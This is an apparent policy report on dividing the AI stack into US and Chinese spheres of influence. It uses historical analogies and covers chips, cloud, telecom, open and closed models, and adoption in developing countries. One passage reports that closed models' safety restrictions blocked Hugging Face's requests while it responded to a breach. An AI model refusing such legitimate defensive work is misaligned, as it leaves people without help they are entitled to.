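| Consenting client | No | No | No | Largely |
| No overlap | Mostly, until 1878 | Yes, outside the shared strip | Yes | No |
| Recognition by the rival | Yes, by letter | Yes, by treaty | Yes, tacitly | No |

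Hungary met every condition except consent. Of the four cases, Cuba came closest to consent because its government had chosen its patron, but it failed most of the other conditions. The superpowers nearly fought a nuclear war over Cuba but did not come close to one over Hungary. Four cases cannot prove much, but they suggest that great powers can stay at peace with each other even when a client state hates the arrangement.

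Whether a country consents to being in a sphere still strongly affects what happens there. The Soviet Union had to use tanks to keep Hungary in its sphere, and Britain's attempt to control Afghanistan led to a war. Hungary counts as a successful use of spheres only if the Soviet invasion does not count as a war.

An AI sphere in Central Asia would start badly by these standards. Kazakhstan belongs to both coalitions and does not want to choose between them, so neither power could claim a consenting client or an area free of overlap.

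### Do spheres calm rivals or encourage them?

O'Rourke and Shifrinson think American critics judge spheres of influence by the wrong comparison, though they do not recommend spheres themselves. Great powers threaten each other with or without spheres, so critics who blame spheres for a conflict need to show that relations would have been better without them. O'Rourke and Shifrinson acknowledge two strategic disasters. Britain conceded the Sudetenland, part of Czechoslovakia, to Hitler in 1938, and the Soviet Union agreed to divide Poland with him in 1939. But they also point to the Concert of Europe, in which the nineteenth-century powers accommodated one another's spheres, and to the long peace between the blocs in Cold War Europe.

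Some of the benefits they describe, such as buffer zones and clear red lines, also appear in Latham. They add that a dominant power can stop its clients from fighting one another. The United States did this in Western Europe by guaranteeing its allies' security, and some scholars partly credit American dominance for the small number of wars between Latin American states. Running a sphere also uses money and attention that a great power might otherwise devote to interventions further away. Finally, rivals can trade adjustments to their spheres for concessions on other subjects, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over Cuba and Turkey.

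O'Rourke and Shifrinson also define a sphere more loosely than Latham does. In their definition, the dominant power has the most influence but not necessarily all of it, and it may tolerate a rival's trade. A Chinese sphere of this kind could include American cloud companies, as long as they did not affect the host country's foreign policy.

The historian Hal Brands and the Asia specialist Charles Edel take the opposite view. In *The disharmony of the Spheres* (2017), they warned that the United States would endanger itself by giving in to Russian and Chinese efforts to change the international system. Brands replied to Allison in 2020, and Democracy Digest's *Don’t pave the way for authoritarian spheres of influence* quotes his prediction that Russian and Chinese spheres would "inevitably be domains of coercion and authoritarianism".

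Brands thinks the case for spheres depends on the rival being insecure and having limited aims. A power that wants greatness may take a concession as a sign that it can get more, and a rising one will want to renegotiate once it is stronger. He notes that clear spheres in Europe did not stop the Soviet Union from provoking repeated crises over Berlin. In a more recent essay, summarised in Hvylya's *The Age of Empires Returns*, Brands gives the example of the United States, which secured its own hemisphere first and then used that position to intervene around the world.

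The older cases support Brands's argument about coercion. Russia used its Persian sphere to occupy territory and remove an official it opposed, and the Soviet Union used its sphere to crush the Hungarian uprising. The evidence on expansion is less clear. Russia took Khiva while promising to leave Afghanistan alone, but after 1907 most of its abuses were in the part of Persia that Britain had conceded to it. The Soviet Union did not attack Austria after Hungary, but six years later it put missiles in Cuba.

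Most of the evidence on both sides is about armies, so it has limited use for AI. Two commercial divisions, one of news and one of television, are closer parallels to AI.

### The news agencies' agreement of 1870

In 1870 the three leading European news agencies, Reuters of London, Havas of Paris and Wolff of Berlin, divided the world's news markets by contract. Broadly, Reuters took the British Empire, Havas took France and southern Europe, and Wolff took Germany, Scandinavia and Russia. Reuters later held East Asia, and Havas held South America. The companies agreed on this division themselves, though all three had ties to their governments and the territories roughly followed the empires.

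Each agency gathered news in its own territory and passed it to the other two. Only the agency that held a territory could sell the combined service there, so a Japanese newspaper that wanted the cartel's news from Paris or Berlin depended on Reuters. The division worked even though an extra copy of news, like an extra copy of software, costs almost nothing, because few companies could afford a worldwide network of correspondents and the telegraph bills.

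The news agency cartel lasted until 1934, except for a break during the First World War. After the war, Reuters and Havas confined Wolff to Germany. American competitors did most to end the cartel. United Press stayed outside it and sold directly to newspapers in South America. The Associated Press, which had long accepted the cartel's territories, then demanded the same freedom. In 1933 it made its own deal with a Japanese agency in Reuters' territory, and the next year Reuters gave up its claim to exclusive markets. By then, radio had made it easier to send news without British cables.

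Governments and rival agencies believed the cartel had political effects. Kent Cooper, who ran the Associated Press, complained that Reuters and Havas told foreigners mainly about American crimes and lynchings. The agencies could shape what people read about distant countries, but they could not direct a government's policy. Japan, for example, was still in Reuters' territory when it invaded Manchuria in 1931, an invasion Britain opposed.

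### PAL and SECAM

European governments tried in the 1960s to agree on one standard for colour television. The main European candidates were SECAM, developed in France, and PAL, developed in West Germany. President de Gaulle's government promoted SECAM as a French achievement and an alternative to American technology. In March 1965, days before an international conference on the subject in Vienna, France and the Soviet Union announced that they would cooperate on SECAM.

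The conference failed to agree, and so did another in Oslo the following year. Most of Western Europe chose PAL. France, the Soviet Union, most of Moscow's allies and many former French colonies chose SECAM. The boundary between the two standards followed the Iron Curtain only in places, because France, a member of the Western alliance, chose SECAM, while communist Yugoslavia and China chose PAL.

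SECAM gave France some sales and prestige but no noticeable influence over Soviet policy. It also did not keep Western programmes out of East Germany. Many East Germans could receive West German television, and a SECAM set showed its PAL broadcasts in black and white because the two standards shared most of the underlying signal. Viewers could add a decoder to get the colour, and East German factories eventually made sets that handled both standards.

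The division lasted about 25 to 45 years, depending on the country. East Germany changed to PAL on reunification in 1990, and several of its neighbours followed. Elsewhere digital broadcasting made the choice irrelevant, and France switched off its last analogue signals in 2011.

### What carries over to software

A contract for a data centre or a national mobile network resembles a Persian railway concession. A government has to sign it, the work takes years, and a rival can easily see who is doing it. Two powers could therefore promise not to bid for such contracts and check whether the other was keeping its promise. By contrast, people can download a model without a government contract or any visible construction.

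A closed model resembles a news agency's service because customers need a fresh supply every day and the supplier can cut them off. The 1870 agreement suggests that a few suppliers can divide the market for such a product for decades, even if the product is easy to copy. But that arrangement could not survive competition from strong outsiders, and AI already has more than three capable suppliers, the number that divided the news. An open-weight model is more like a television standard, because its developer cannot stop users from modifying it, just as France could not stop East German viewers from adding a PAL decoder to their sets.

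These cases provide little evidence of how far AI suppliers could influence the governments that depend on them. AI could process a ministry's files or make decisions about tax and policing. Reuters, a news agency, and SECAM, a colour television standard, had no such role, so their weak political effects may understate what an AI supplier could do. The Persian telegraph concessions were more closely tied to government administration, but they came with debts and Russian troops, so it is impossible to tell how much control the telegraph lines alone would have given.

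## Which parts of the AI stack can be divided

Two powers can divide a market only if someone can withhold the product from certain customers and detect when those customers get it anyway. AI chips meet both conditions fairly well, published model weights meet neither, and the other layers fall somewhere in between. A bargain that assigned whole countries to American or Chinese AI would therefore hold in some layers and fail in others.

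### How BCG and Rhodium compared the two stacks

BCG's *The Great Divide* (Lang, Duranton and colleagues, 2026) compared countries on 19 indicators in six groups: capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and computing power. On most indicators, the leading country scores 1 and the others score in proportion. China scores about 0.62 for data-centre capacity, for example, but would score about 0.13 if the indicator counted only AI computing. The study found that the United States has kept its overall lead, while China has been catching up in computing power.

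These scores measure how much AI each country can supply, but not whether a customer can combine suppliers. BCG's finding that companies can barely mix the two stacks inside either country comes from a separate, mostly qualitative analysis of the layers. As recently as 2024, BCG had found that countries and companies could combine the stacks.

Rhodium's Goujon and colleagues scored individual products by market share, then averaged the scores to rate each of eight layers from 0 to 4. Averages can hide small products that a whole industry needs. China produces about 79 per cent of the world's germanium, a metal used in the cores of fibre-optic cables. The germanium market is tiny, but one rack of AI chips can need dozens of times more fibre than an ordinary rack, so a shortage could delay data centres everywhere. The ratings are therefore better evidence of who sells most than of who could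 shut out a rival.

### Chips and chipmaking tools

Governments can count chips and stop them at a border, and few companies make the best ones. Washington's main tool is the export licence, which it also requires for many foreign-made chips that rely on American technology. Some inputs have even fewer suppliers. According to Goujon and colleagues, two South Korean companies hold about 85 per cent of the market for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, and the American company Micron has the rest. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. The United States therefore needs Dutch, Japanese and South Korean help to keep China out of this layer.

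So far the controls have left China with few chips to export. TSMC's capacity for chips more advanced than the 7-nanometre generation is more than 11 times the 7-nanometre capacity of Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC. Rhodium estimates that China could make enough processor dies for between 1.2 million and 6 million Ascend chips in 2027, depending on how many dies are usable and how much factory capacity goes to AI. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory may keep Huawei well below the higher figure. By comparison, Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025.

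Huawei reportedly tried to sell small numbers of Ascend chips in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but the efforts faded under the threat of American retaliation. Rhodium also calculates that a Huawei system built on the Ascend 910C needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 system for the same computing, so a country with 100 megawatts to spare would get only 40 per cent as much computing from Huawei. If Washington left such a country to China today, it might end up with very little AI computing.

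Smugglers can evade chip controls because chips are small and valuable, and a buyer in a third country can resell them. Chipmaking machines are harder to hide and need regular servicing. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would press allies to stop their companies from servicing restricted machines already in Chinese factories. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in April 2026, according to a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city government, but it was not yet law when Rhodium described it in August. Foreign companies still had about three-quarters of the Chinese market for chipmaking machines, but the five largest Chinese manufacturers' sales were growing by 36 per cent a year while those of their five largest foreign rivals were shrinking slightly. Controls on these machines will probably become less effective as Chinese versions improve.

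China now blocks some chips that the United States is willing to let companies sell there. In January 2026 the Commerce Department eased its review of licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified* (2026). But BCG reports that China has not let major companies, including ByteDance, deploy the American chips, and requires state-funded data centres to use domestic ones.

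### Data centres and cloud services

A data centre is fixed in place, but customers anywhere can rent its computing power. A Chinese developer that cannot import Nvidia chips can lease them in another country and send its data there, without any chip entering China. Goujon and colleagues report that Chinese developers have leased computing power abroad in ways that American export controls do not cover. Congress has considered restricting such remote access, according to IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a briefing from a technology-security institute. Any such rule would depend on cloud companies knowing who their customers are, and a customer can hide behind a subsidiary or a reseller.

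The host government can keep out a foreign cloud through its procurement rules or by requiring certain data to stay with local companies. The supplier's government can act faster by ordering the company to suspend a customer, which may take less than a day. Chips that a customer has already bought keep working, so buying chips protects a country better than renting them, at least until it needs replacements.

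American companies are far ahead in this layer, but the size of the gap depends on which companies are included. Rhodium finds that American AI companies spent ten times as much on data centres as Chinese ones in 2025, up from five times in 2022 and 2023. BCG's totals for the largest technology companies are more than $400 billion for American companies and $63 billion for Chinese ones, a ratio of a little over six. Rhodium expects Chinese cloud companies to have limited capacity to compete abroad before 2030.

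### Telecom equipment

Mobile networks are the easiest layer to divide country by country. Regulators can see whose base stations are installed, and operators usually keep them for years. China reportedly told its operators to reserve at least 70 per cent of their 4G purchases for Huawei and ZTE, and more than 90 per cent for 5G. The United States has been closing its market further. Another Shenzhen bulletin lists a ban that the Federal Communications Commission issued in mid-2026 on telecom equipment it had already designated a security risk. By August the commission also planned to limit imports of new Chinese data-centre equipment, according to a later issue.

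Components are harder to exclude than brands, because a device from a trusted company may contain a Chinese communications module. Even in a country with a Huawei mobile network, some traffic travels partly over other companies' infrastructure. Goujon and colleagues found that G7+ companies installed nearly 90 per cent of new undersea cables between 2020 and 2024, so a message that starts at a Chinese base station may well leave the country through a French or Japanese cable.

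### Closed models and distillation

Developers of closed models can refuse customers, and American companies officially refuse users in China. But *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that many Chinese researchers reach the models through proxies, which are servers abroad that hide where a request comes from. Chinese authorities had tolerated this but have recently told users to uninstall Anthropic's products.

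Even a small group of users can copy some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, without seeing its weights. They send the model a large number of questions, save its answers, and train their own weaker model to give similar answers to the same questions.

Collecting the answers is fairly cheap. BCG gives a price of $11.25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. At that price, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $11,250, and a hundred million would cost about $1.1 million, far less than training a leading model from scratch. The developer still needs a capable model to start with and enough chips to train it. It can also copy only the skills that the answers reveal, so distillation is better for catching up with the leading models than for overtaking them.

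A distiller's questions can look much like an ordinary customer's, especially if they come from many accounts. Companies can watch for unusual patterns and check identities. Goujon and colleagues suggest that Washington could impose stricter identity checks. They also say that without better information about who queries American models and who rents American chips, it will remain hard to tell how much of China's progress depends on either.

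### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses whatever control it had while the model was closed. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July. At half a byte per parameter, its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Moonshot could delete the original file or change the licence for its next model, but existing copies would work as before. A recall would require finding every copy and making its holder delete it, and anyone who kept one could share it again.

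Goujon and colleagues give an example of why this matters to users. When Hugging Face detected a breach of its systems, it first tried using closed models, but their safety restrictions blocked its requests. The company then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, on its own machines to contain the attack.

A ministry that lost access to later releases would keep its old copy, but at the current pace of progress that copy would soon fall well behind. Running it would also take a lot of hardware. Storing 1.4 terabytes of weights would take at least ten Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, and processing users' requests would take more memory. Washington cannot take back the file, but it can limit how many people the ministry can serve by restricting chips.

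### Applications and standards

A government can block an application's website, forbid officials to use it or order app stores to remove it. Users can often get round a ban with proxies, but most people will not bother, so a ban can still remove most of an application's market. It is much harder to tell which model an application uses. MacCarthy reports that the American companies Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models, as does the coding tool Cursor. Banning Chinese applications would not keep out the Chinese models used in American ones.

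Business software companies could do more to exclude a model, because they choose which models their products offer. Goujon and colleagues count 37 American companies with annual revenue above $1 billion from software sold over the internet, and no Chinese ones. If Washington pressed those 37 companies to drop Qwen, many foreign customers would stop using it even if their own governments did nothing.

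Standards tend to divide countries along lines that have little to do with alliances, as they did with colour television. In the 6-gigahertz radio band, for example, China has assigned the upper part to mobile networks, while the United States has opened the whole band to Wi-Fi. Brazil, India and several EU countries have signalled that they will follow China, while Canada, South Korea and Saudi Arabia have sided with the United States, though few of these governments would describe the choice as joining a bloc.

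### Will hardware split while software stays porous?

The commentary in Caixin Global predicts that chips and infrastructure will separate into two systems while models continue to cross between them. BCG and Rhodium support much of this. Lang and colleagues at BCG find that open-weight models may still run on either power's hardware, whereas most working AI code would have to be rewritten to do so. Rhodium reports that many companies already use several models at once. The American cryptocurrency company Coinbase nearly halved its spending on AI, partly by sending engineers' routine requests to Chinese open-weight models.

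But software may become harder to move between the two spheres. BCG expects Chinese and American developers to tune their models for their own country's chips, which would make it more expensive to run those models on the other country's chips even if no government forbade it. DeepSeek's V4, which has a version for Huawei's chips, may be an early sign of this.

Hardware is also less separate than the prediction implies. Chinese factories depend on foreign machines, and American robots need Chinese magnets. The supply of AI chips to third countries is not yet much divided, because the United States can supply or withhold them in quantity and China can do neither. The prediction is a good guide to where governments could enforce a boundary, but countries do not have two complete systems to choose from.

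### Limits on releasing and using models

Both governments have looked for ways to make models easier to withhold. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the Chinese government had talked with developers about limiting foreign access to their models and about tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. The talks became public in July 2026. The following month, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) observed that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not yet decided how to balance them.

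On 16 October, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The public could comment until 15 November. One part took effect immediately. Until the revised list comes into force, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) requires companies to register before they sell or license a listed technology abroad. Technology that is already public is exempt, so the rule does not affect existing copies of Kimi K3.

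The proposed thresholds for large models are more than 10^26 training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) attributes these figures to Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. A successor to Kimi K3 would probably meet at least one of the thresholds. However, the proposal offers automatic licences for open-source releases, and the account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. In The Straits Times, Catherine Thorbecke's *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is letting open models flow abroad while making clear that it could stop them.

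The proposal is more lenient towards access that a supplier can cut off. According to Xinhua's report of the ministry's explanation, installing a restricted model on a customer's machines abroad would count as a technology export, but offering it through a website, app or programming interface would not. If officials later tightened licensing, foreign customers would have to use Chinese models over a network, much as they use American ones. Beijing could then exclude a country from new Chinese models, which is hard to do while developers publish the weights. The ministry also promised easier exports for cooperation among WAICO members, so membership could begin to affect access to technology.

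Developers may also close their models for commercial reasons. Open releases bring in little direct revenue, and Rhodium notes that some Chinese companies now require large commercial users to negotiate a separate licence.

When MacCarthy described American limits on Chinese models in July, they applied mainly to government use, and there was no general ban on private use. The Defense Department and other agencies had banned the models from their systems, and some state attorneys general wanted Congress to extend the ban to all government devices. The analyst Paul Triolo listed several ways to impose wider restrictions, including a national emergency order and rules for critical infrastructure. MacCarthy would instead require sites such as Hugging Face to check that foreign open models had passed American safety tests before hosting them. This would affect casual users, but others could download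 the same files from a site outside the United States.

According to the Shenzhen bulletin of 6 July, the Commerce Department has revoked Washington's June order against foreign use of Anthropic's models. Washington still has the power to issue another.

### A country that uses both stacks

A hypothetical country has a Huawei 5G network and a state-owned data centre with Nvidia chips. Its welfare ministry uses the data centre to run an advice service on a downloaded copy of Alibaba's Qwen, and keeps the service's website and records on an American cloud. A citizen's question travels from a phone through a Huawei base station to the American cloud, which passes it to Qwen on the Nvidia chips and sends back the answer.

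| Layer | Supplier | Possible interruption | Effect on the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile network | Huawei | Beijing stops spare parts and updates | Gets worse over months or years |
| Chips | Nvidia | Washington refuses licences for more chips | Keeps running but cannot grow |
| Cloud | American company | Washington orders the company to suspend the ministry | Stops almost at once |
| Model | Alibaba | Beijing blocks later versions of Qwen | Keeps running on the old version |

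The country's mobile network is close to being in a Chinese sphere, because the country cannot afford to replace Huawei. Its chips are close to being in an American sphere, because Huawei has few to sell and Washington discourages buyers. Its AI model is in neither sphere, because the country can keep Qwen whatever Beijing decides, or switch to Google's Gemma as the Ugandan developer did. Whether its cloud is in an American sphere depends on the contract. If the ministry can move its records to another company at a reasonable price, the American supplier has a share of the market but not a sphere of influence.

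This country would therefore belong to China's sphere if measured by model downloads, but to the United States' if measured by computing power. Such overlap was one reason earlier spheres were less stable. Either power might also use its strongest layer to change the others. Washington could refuse new Nvidia chips until the government removed Huawei equipment from the data centre, a condition the Carnegie Endowment recommends for local companies that receive large quantities of the chips. Beijing could respond by threatening to stop maintaining the mobile network.

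It is hard to say what leaving this country to China would mean. If Washington only stopped subsidising American offers, the service built on a Chinese model would continue unchanged. If it also stopped licensing chips, the service could not grow. A tacit bargain would have to cover particular layers as well as countries, and without a written agreement, the two governments could easily disagree about which layers they had conceded.

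## What developing countries actually buy and use

Huawei leads the market for mobile networks in Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, but no Chinese company has a comparable lead there in chatbots. The evidence on telecoms is also better, because analysts can add up what operators pay for equipment. Many AI models are free, and nobody records where people run them.

### Telecom equipment

Outside China, Huawei has 21 per cent of the telecom equipment market and ZTE has 4 per cent, according to the research firm Dell'Oro. Those figures include North America, where Huawei sells almost nothing. Commentators often cite the two companies' shares outside North America instead, which are about 40 per cent for Huawei and 14 per cent for ZTE. Alexis Serfaty, a political-risk consultant writing for the Washington think tank CEPA, uses these higher figures to argue that the American campaign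 to exclude Huawei from 5G has largely failed. They match Dell'Oro's estimates for the first half of 2025, which Kizhakedath reports in *Huawei hikes share in global telecom equipment market*, but they include China, the home market of both companies.

By a rough calculation, Huawei had about 30 per cent of the market outside China and North America. It had 31 per cent of the world market and 40 per cent outside North America, so North America must account for about 22 per cent of the total. Leaving out China raises Nokia's share from 13 to 17 per cent and Ericsson's from 12 to 16, so China must account for about a quarter. The rest of the world is then about 53 per cent of the market, and Huawei's sales outside China equal 16 per cent of the world total. The same method gives ZTE about 6 per cent of the market outside China and North America. Both estimates include Europe, Japan and South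 Korea, so the Chinese share in developing countries alone is probably higher.

Huawei has continued to grow, reaching 41 per cent of the telecom equipment market outside North America in 2025, according to TelecomLead's *Huawei Achieves 41% Global Telecom Equipment Market Share*. In the first half of 2026, it gained share outside China, while Ericsson and Nokia together lost about three percentage points, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Telecom Equipment Market Extends Recovery as AI Infrastructure Spending Accelerates*.

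Those totals cover routers, fibre and home broadband as well as mobile networks. For base stations and their software alone, the research firm Omdia ranks suppliers by region. TelecomTV's *RAN market stabilises at $35bn* gives its ranking by 2025 revenue:

| Region | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East and Africa | Huawei | Nokia | Ericsson |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Huawei | Ericsson | Nokia |
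| Asia and Oceania | Huawei | ZTE | Ericsson |
| Europe | Ericsson | Nokia | Huawei |
| North America | Ericsson | Nokia | Samsung |

The Asian ranking appears to include China, which would explain ZTE's second place. Huawei leads in Africa and Latin America but has not shut out European competitors, which rank second and third. Omdia analyst Rémy Pascal told RCR Wireless News that some regions lean towards Chinese suppliers and others towards Western ones (*Emerging markets drove global RAN growth in Q1, Omdia says*, 2026).

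Serfaty says buyers choose Huawei and ZTE for low prices, finance, fast construction, maintenance and the convenience of getting a whole network from one company. He also cites about $2.2 trillion in overseas loans and grants since 2000, mostly from Chinese state lenders. That total covers every kind of project, so it is weak evidence of how much finance mattered in telecoms. Direct evidence on price is also scarce. In *Market Landscape*, Pascal (2025) writes that price is critical to an operator's choice but that suppliers keep it highly confidential.

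The evidence that arriving early helps a supplier is stronger. Most operators built their first 5G networks on top of their 4G ones, and Pascal finds that they usually bought the 5G radios from their 4G supplier. A company that won a 4G contract ten years ago therefore started well ahead in 5G. But operators sometimes switch. Nokia, Ericsson and Huawei have each won more than 20 5G contracts by displacing a competitor or supplying a new operator. Western companies gained partly from bans on Chinese equipment in rich countries, while Chinese companies made many of their gains in emerging markets.

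### Downloads and derivatives of open-weight models

The most quoted statistics on open-weight models come from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In August 2026 the site listed 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, according to Constellation Research. A derivative is a model made by modifying a published one, for example by training it on Swahili text or compressing it to run on a less powerful computer. Developers were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. Munga thinks Washington should take the gap seriously as a sign that developers like the product, but not as a sign that they have sided with China.

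Alibaba reports more Qwen downloads than Hugging Face does, and press reports often mix the two counts. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, attributes the totals of 3 billion downloads and more than 300,000 derivatives to a company statement. Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам*. The 418 million downloads for Google are also Hugging Face's count, so a fairer comparison uses its figure for Qwen, which is about five times Google's, instead of Alibaba's, which is about seven times. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found at the start of 2026 that Qwen accounted for most of the adoption of Chinese open models and DeepSeek for some, while newer developers such as Moonshot had little.

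These download counts do not record the downloader's country, so they cannot show what developing countries use. They also leave out closed models, so Qwen's lead is only over other open-weight models. Nor do they measure how much a model is used after it is downloaded. A bank could serve a million customers from a single download of Qwen, and a student could download ten models in an afternoon and never use them again.

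Traffic between software and models is a better sign of real use. On OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models led American ones by a wide margin from the summer of 2025, with DeepSeek ahead of Qwen. But OpenRouter's data exclude requests that customers send directly to OpenAI and requests to models that ministries run on their own machines.

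### Chatbot users by country

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product early in the year. It was 70.1 per cent in the United Arab Emirates and 63.4 per cent in Singapore. iAfrica reports far lower figures for African countries from the same data: about 15 per cent in Namibia and Botswana, 10.1 per cent in Nigeria, 8.7 per cent in Kenya and under 8 per cent in Uganda, Tanzania and Ethiopia.

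Microsoft bases these estimates on anonymous data from its own products, then adjusts for internet access, devices and operating systems. The adjustments matter most where people go online mainly by phone, since few phones run Microsoft's operating system. The African figures are therefore probably less reliable than the European ones, but the gap between Kenya and Singapore is too large to be a measurement error.

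Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) also estimates that DeepSeek's chatbot had 89 per cent of the market in China, 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia. Its use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions, and Cloud Wars puts its share at between 11 and 20 per cent across large parts of the continent.

Even at the top of that range, other companies' chatbots have most of the African market. Fewer than nine in a hundred working-age Kenyans use any AI, so if DeepSeek's share in Kenya were 20 per cent, fewer than two in a hundred would be using it. The other users probably rely mostly on American products, though some may use Chinese chatbots that Microsoft did not measure separately.

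Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's success in Africa to a free service that needs no credit card and to promotion with partners such as Huawei. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's popularity also correlated with its being the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese companies. The default setting may have brought in users who would not have looked for DeepSeek, but the correlation does not prove this, because people who buy cheap phones may also be the least willing to pay for a chatbot.

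A simpler explanation for the Belarusian and Cuban figures is that American services face restrictions in both countries, so many people there could not easily choose ChatGPT. The popularity of a free app also does not give it an established place in government, since a student in Nairobi can delete DeepSeek in a few seconds.

### Did American export controls help Chinese models spread?

Chip controls could have made open-weight models more attractive, because developers who fear losing access to American technology have a reason to use models they can keep. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in policy documents, model releases, scientific papers, patents and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

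Their main test counted "forks", copies of a shared project that programmers make in their own accounts. It covered four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking; the export controls of October 2022; and the tighter controls of October 2023 and December 2024. For each event, they compared the weekly number of forks with the number in the week before the event, separating Chinese from American programmers and projects related to large language models from other projects. The other projects served as a check, since a public holiday, for example, should affect both kinds.

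After the events, Chinese programmers' forks of language-model projects rose by an average of 0.143 per project per week, while American programmers' forks rose by 0.012. The difference was largest around the chip controls.

Jin and colleagues describe this as an association, and their data could not show causation. They did not know where the programmers were, so they counted all activity up to and including hour 17 of the day as Chinese and all later activity as American. If the hours are in Universal Time, as GitHub's usually are, this method counted programmers working normal hours in Nairobi or Jakarta as Chinese, along with New Yorkers working in the morning. DeepSeek also released its V3 model 24 days after the December 2024 controls, and that release could have increased forking even without the controls.

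The test also does not directly measure adoption of Chinese models, because a Chinese programmer who copied Meta's Llama project would add to the total. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers used American open models extensively. They made no separate estimate for any developing country. Their results are consistent with controls having pushed Chinese programmers towards open models, but are not evidence that controls led customers in Africa to choose Qwen.

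Other results in the study are better evidence of whether AI use follows national lines. Researchers at American and Chinese institutions mentioned Chinese open models in their papers at broadly similar rates. But American patents often mentioned Llama, ChatGPT and Claude and almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use Chinese models without disclosing it in documents that lawyers review. If so, official records in other countries may also understate the use of Chinese models.

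The study also compared 1,981 open-weight models on standard tests. The best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the official releases, and their lead was largest among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. A small team with limited computing power can therefore improve on the models Alibaba or Google gives away, at least for a particular task.

### Uganda's Sunflower

Uganda has about 40 languages, and the largest AI companies serve few of them. ChatGPT officially supported 59 languages worldwide in 2025, according to *Sunflower* (2025), the technical paper on a Ugandan model of the same name. China Media Project reported that the head of Sunbird AI, the Ugandan non-profit that developed the model, said big technology companies would not cover Uganda's languages because there was no money in them.

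In October 2025 Sunbird, working with the Ugandan government, launched Sunflower, a model that translates, answers questions and writes in Ugandan languages. Sunbird built it by further training Alibaba's Qwen 3, in two versions with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. Uganda's Ministry of ICT presented Sunflower as a symbol of "inclusion, independence, and national pride" and said that people often called it "the ChatGPT for Uganda". The ministry evidently saw no contradiction in basing a symbol of independence on a Chinese model. There is less of one than there would be with a closed model, because Qwen 3's weights are open and Alibaba cannot switch Sunflower off.

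Sunbird later used Google's Gemma for new work, partly because, as Munga reports, Gemma could be trained on speech as well as text, which matters where many people cannot read well. Sunbird's preview model, *Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B*, handles text and speech in 69 African languages. It has about 5 billion parameters, which would take up 2.5 gigabytes at half a byte each, compared with 16 gigabytes for the largest Qwen version.

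Sunbird still builds on Qwen, though, and has released *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B*, a preview based on a newer Alibaba model. A developer can keep both models because each costs little to try, and can choose between them for each task.

The case also shows that derivative counts are a poor measure of use. Sunbird's page on Hugging Face lists at least four models based on Qwen, one of them only a compressed copy of another, and at least two based on Gemma. One Ugandan non-profit has therefore probably added four to Alibaba's total and two to Google's. The page showed 783 downloads for the new Qwen version and 563 for the Gemma one. Those numbers are tiny for a country of Uganda's size, although they exclude people who use Sunflower through a website or a government service.

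Other African developers have made both choices. Crane AI Labs built a Swahili model on Gemma that runs offline on a phone, then released one for Luganda, Uganda's most widely spoken language, according to Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap*. In Kenya, researchers want governments to build their own systems on Chinese open models instead of importing finished products, as Njaaga reports in *Kenya researchers push African ownership of Chinese AI models*. Developers in both countries want local control, and both American and Chinese open weights can provide it.

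Language can matter in richer countries too. Microsoft partly attributes a rise in South Korean AI use, from 25.9 to 30.7 per cent during 2025, to AI models' improved Korean. The best free version of ChatGPT once scored 16 on the national university entrance exam, and GPT-5 scored 100. No company has made a comparable effort for most African languages, so a supplier that did might gain users whichever country it came from.

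### Southeast Asia and Latin America

Which AI suppliers Southeast Asian countries choose depends a good deal on how many want their business. In *China's Plan to Win the AI Race in Southeast Asia*, Lee sorts the region's countries by how much control they have over their AI policies. Singapore can choose its partners and mostly works with Western companies on important systems. Its telecom company StarHub collaborates with Huawei and ZTE on research and niche projects but buys key infrastructure from Western and Japanese firms. Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar attract little interest from companies in rich countries and tend to adopt Chinese technology and standards.

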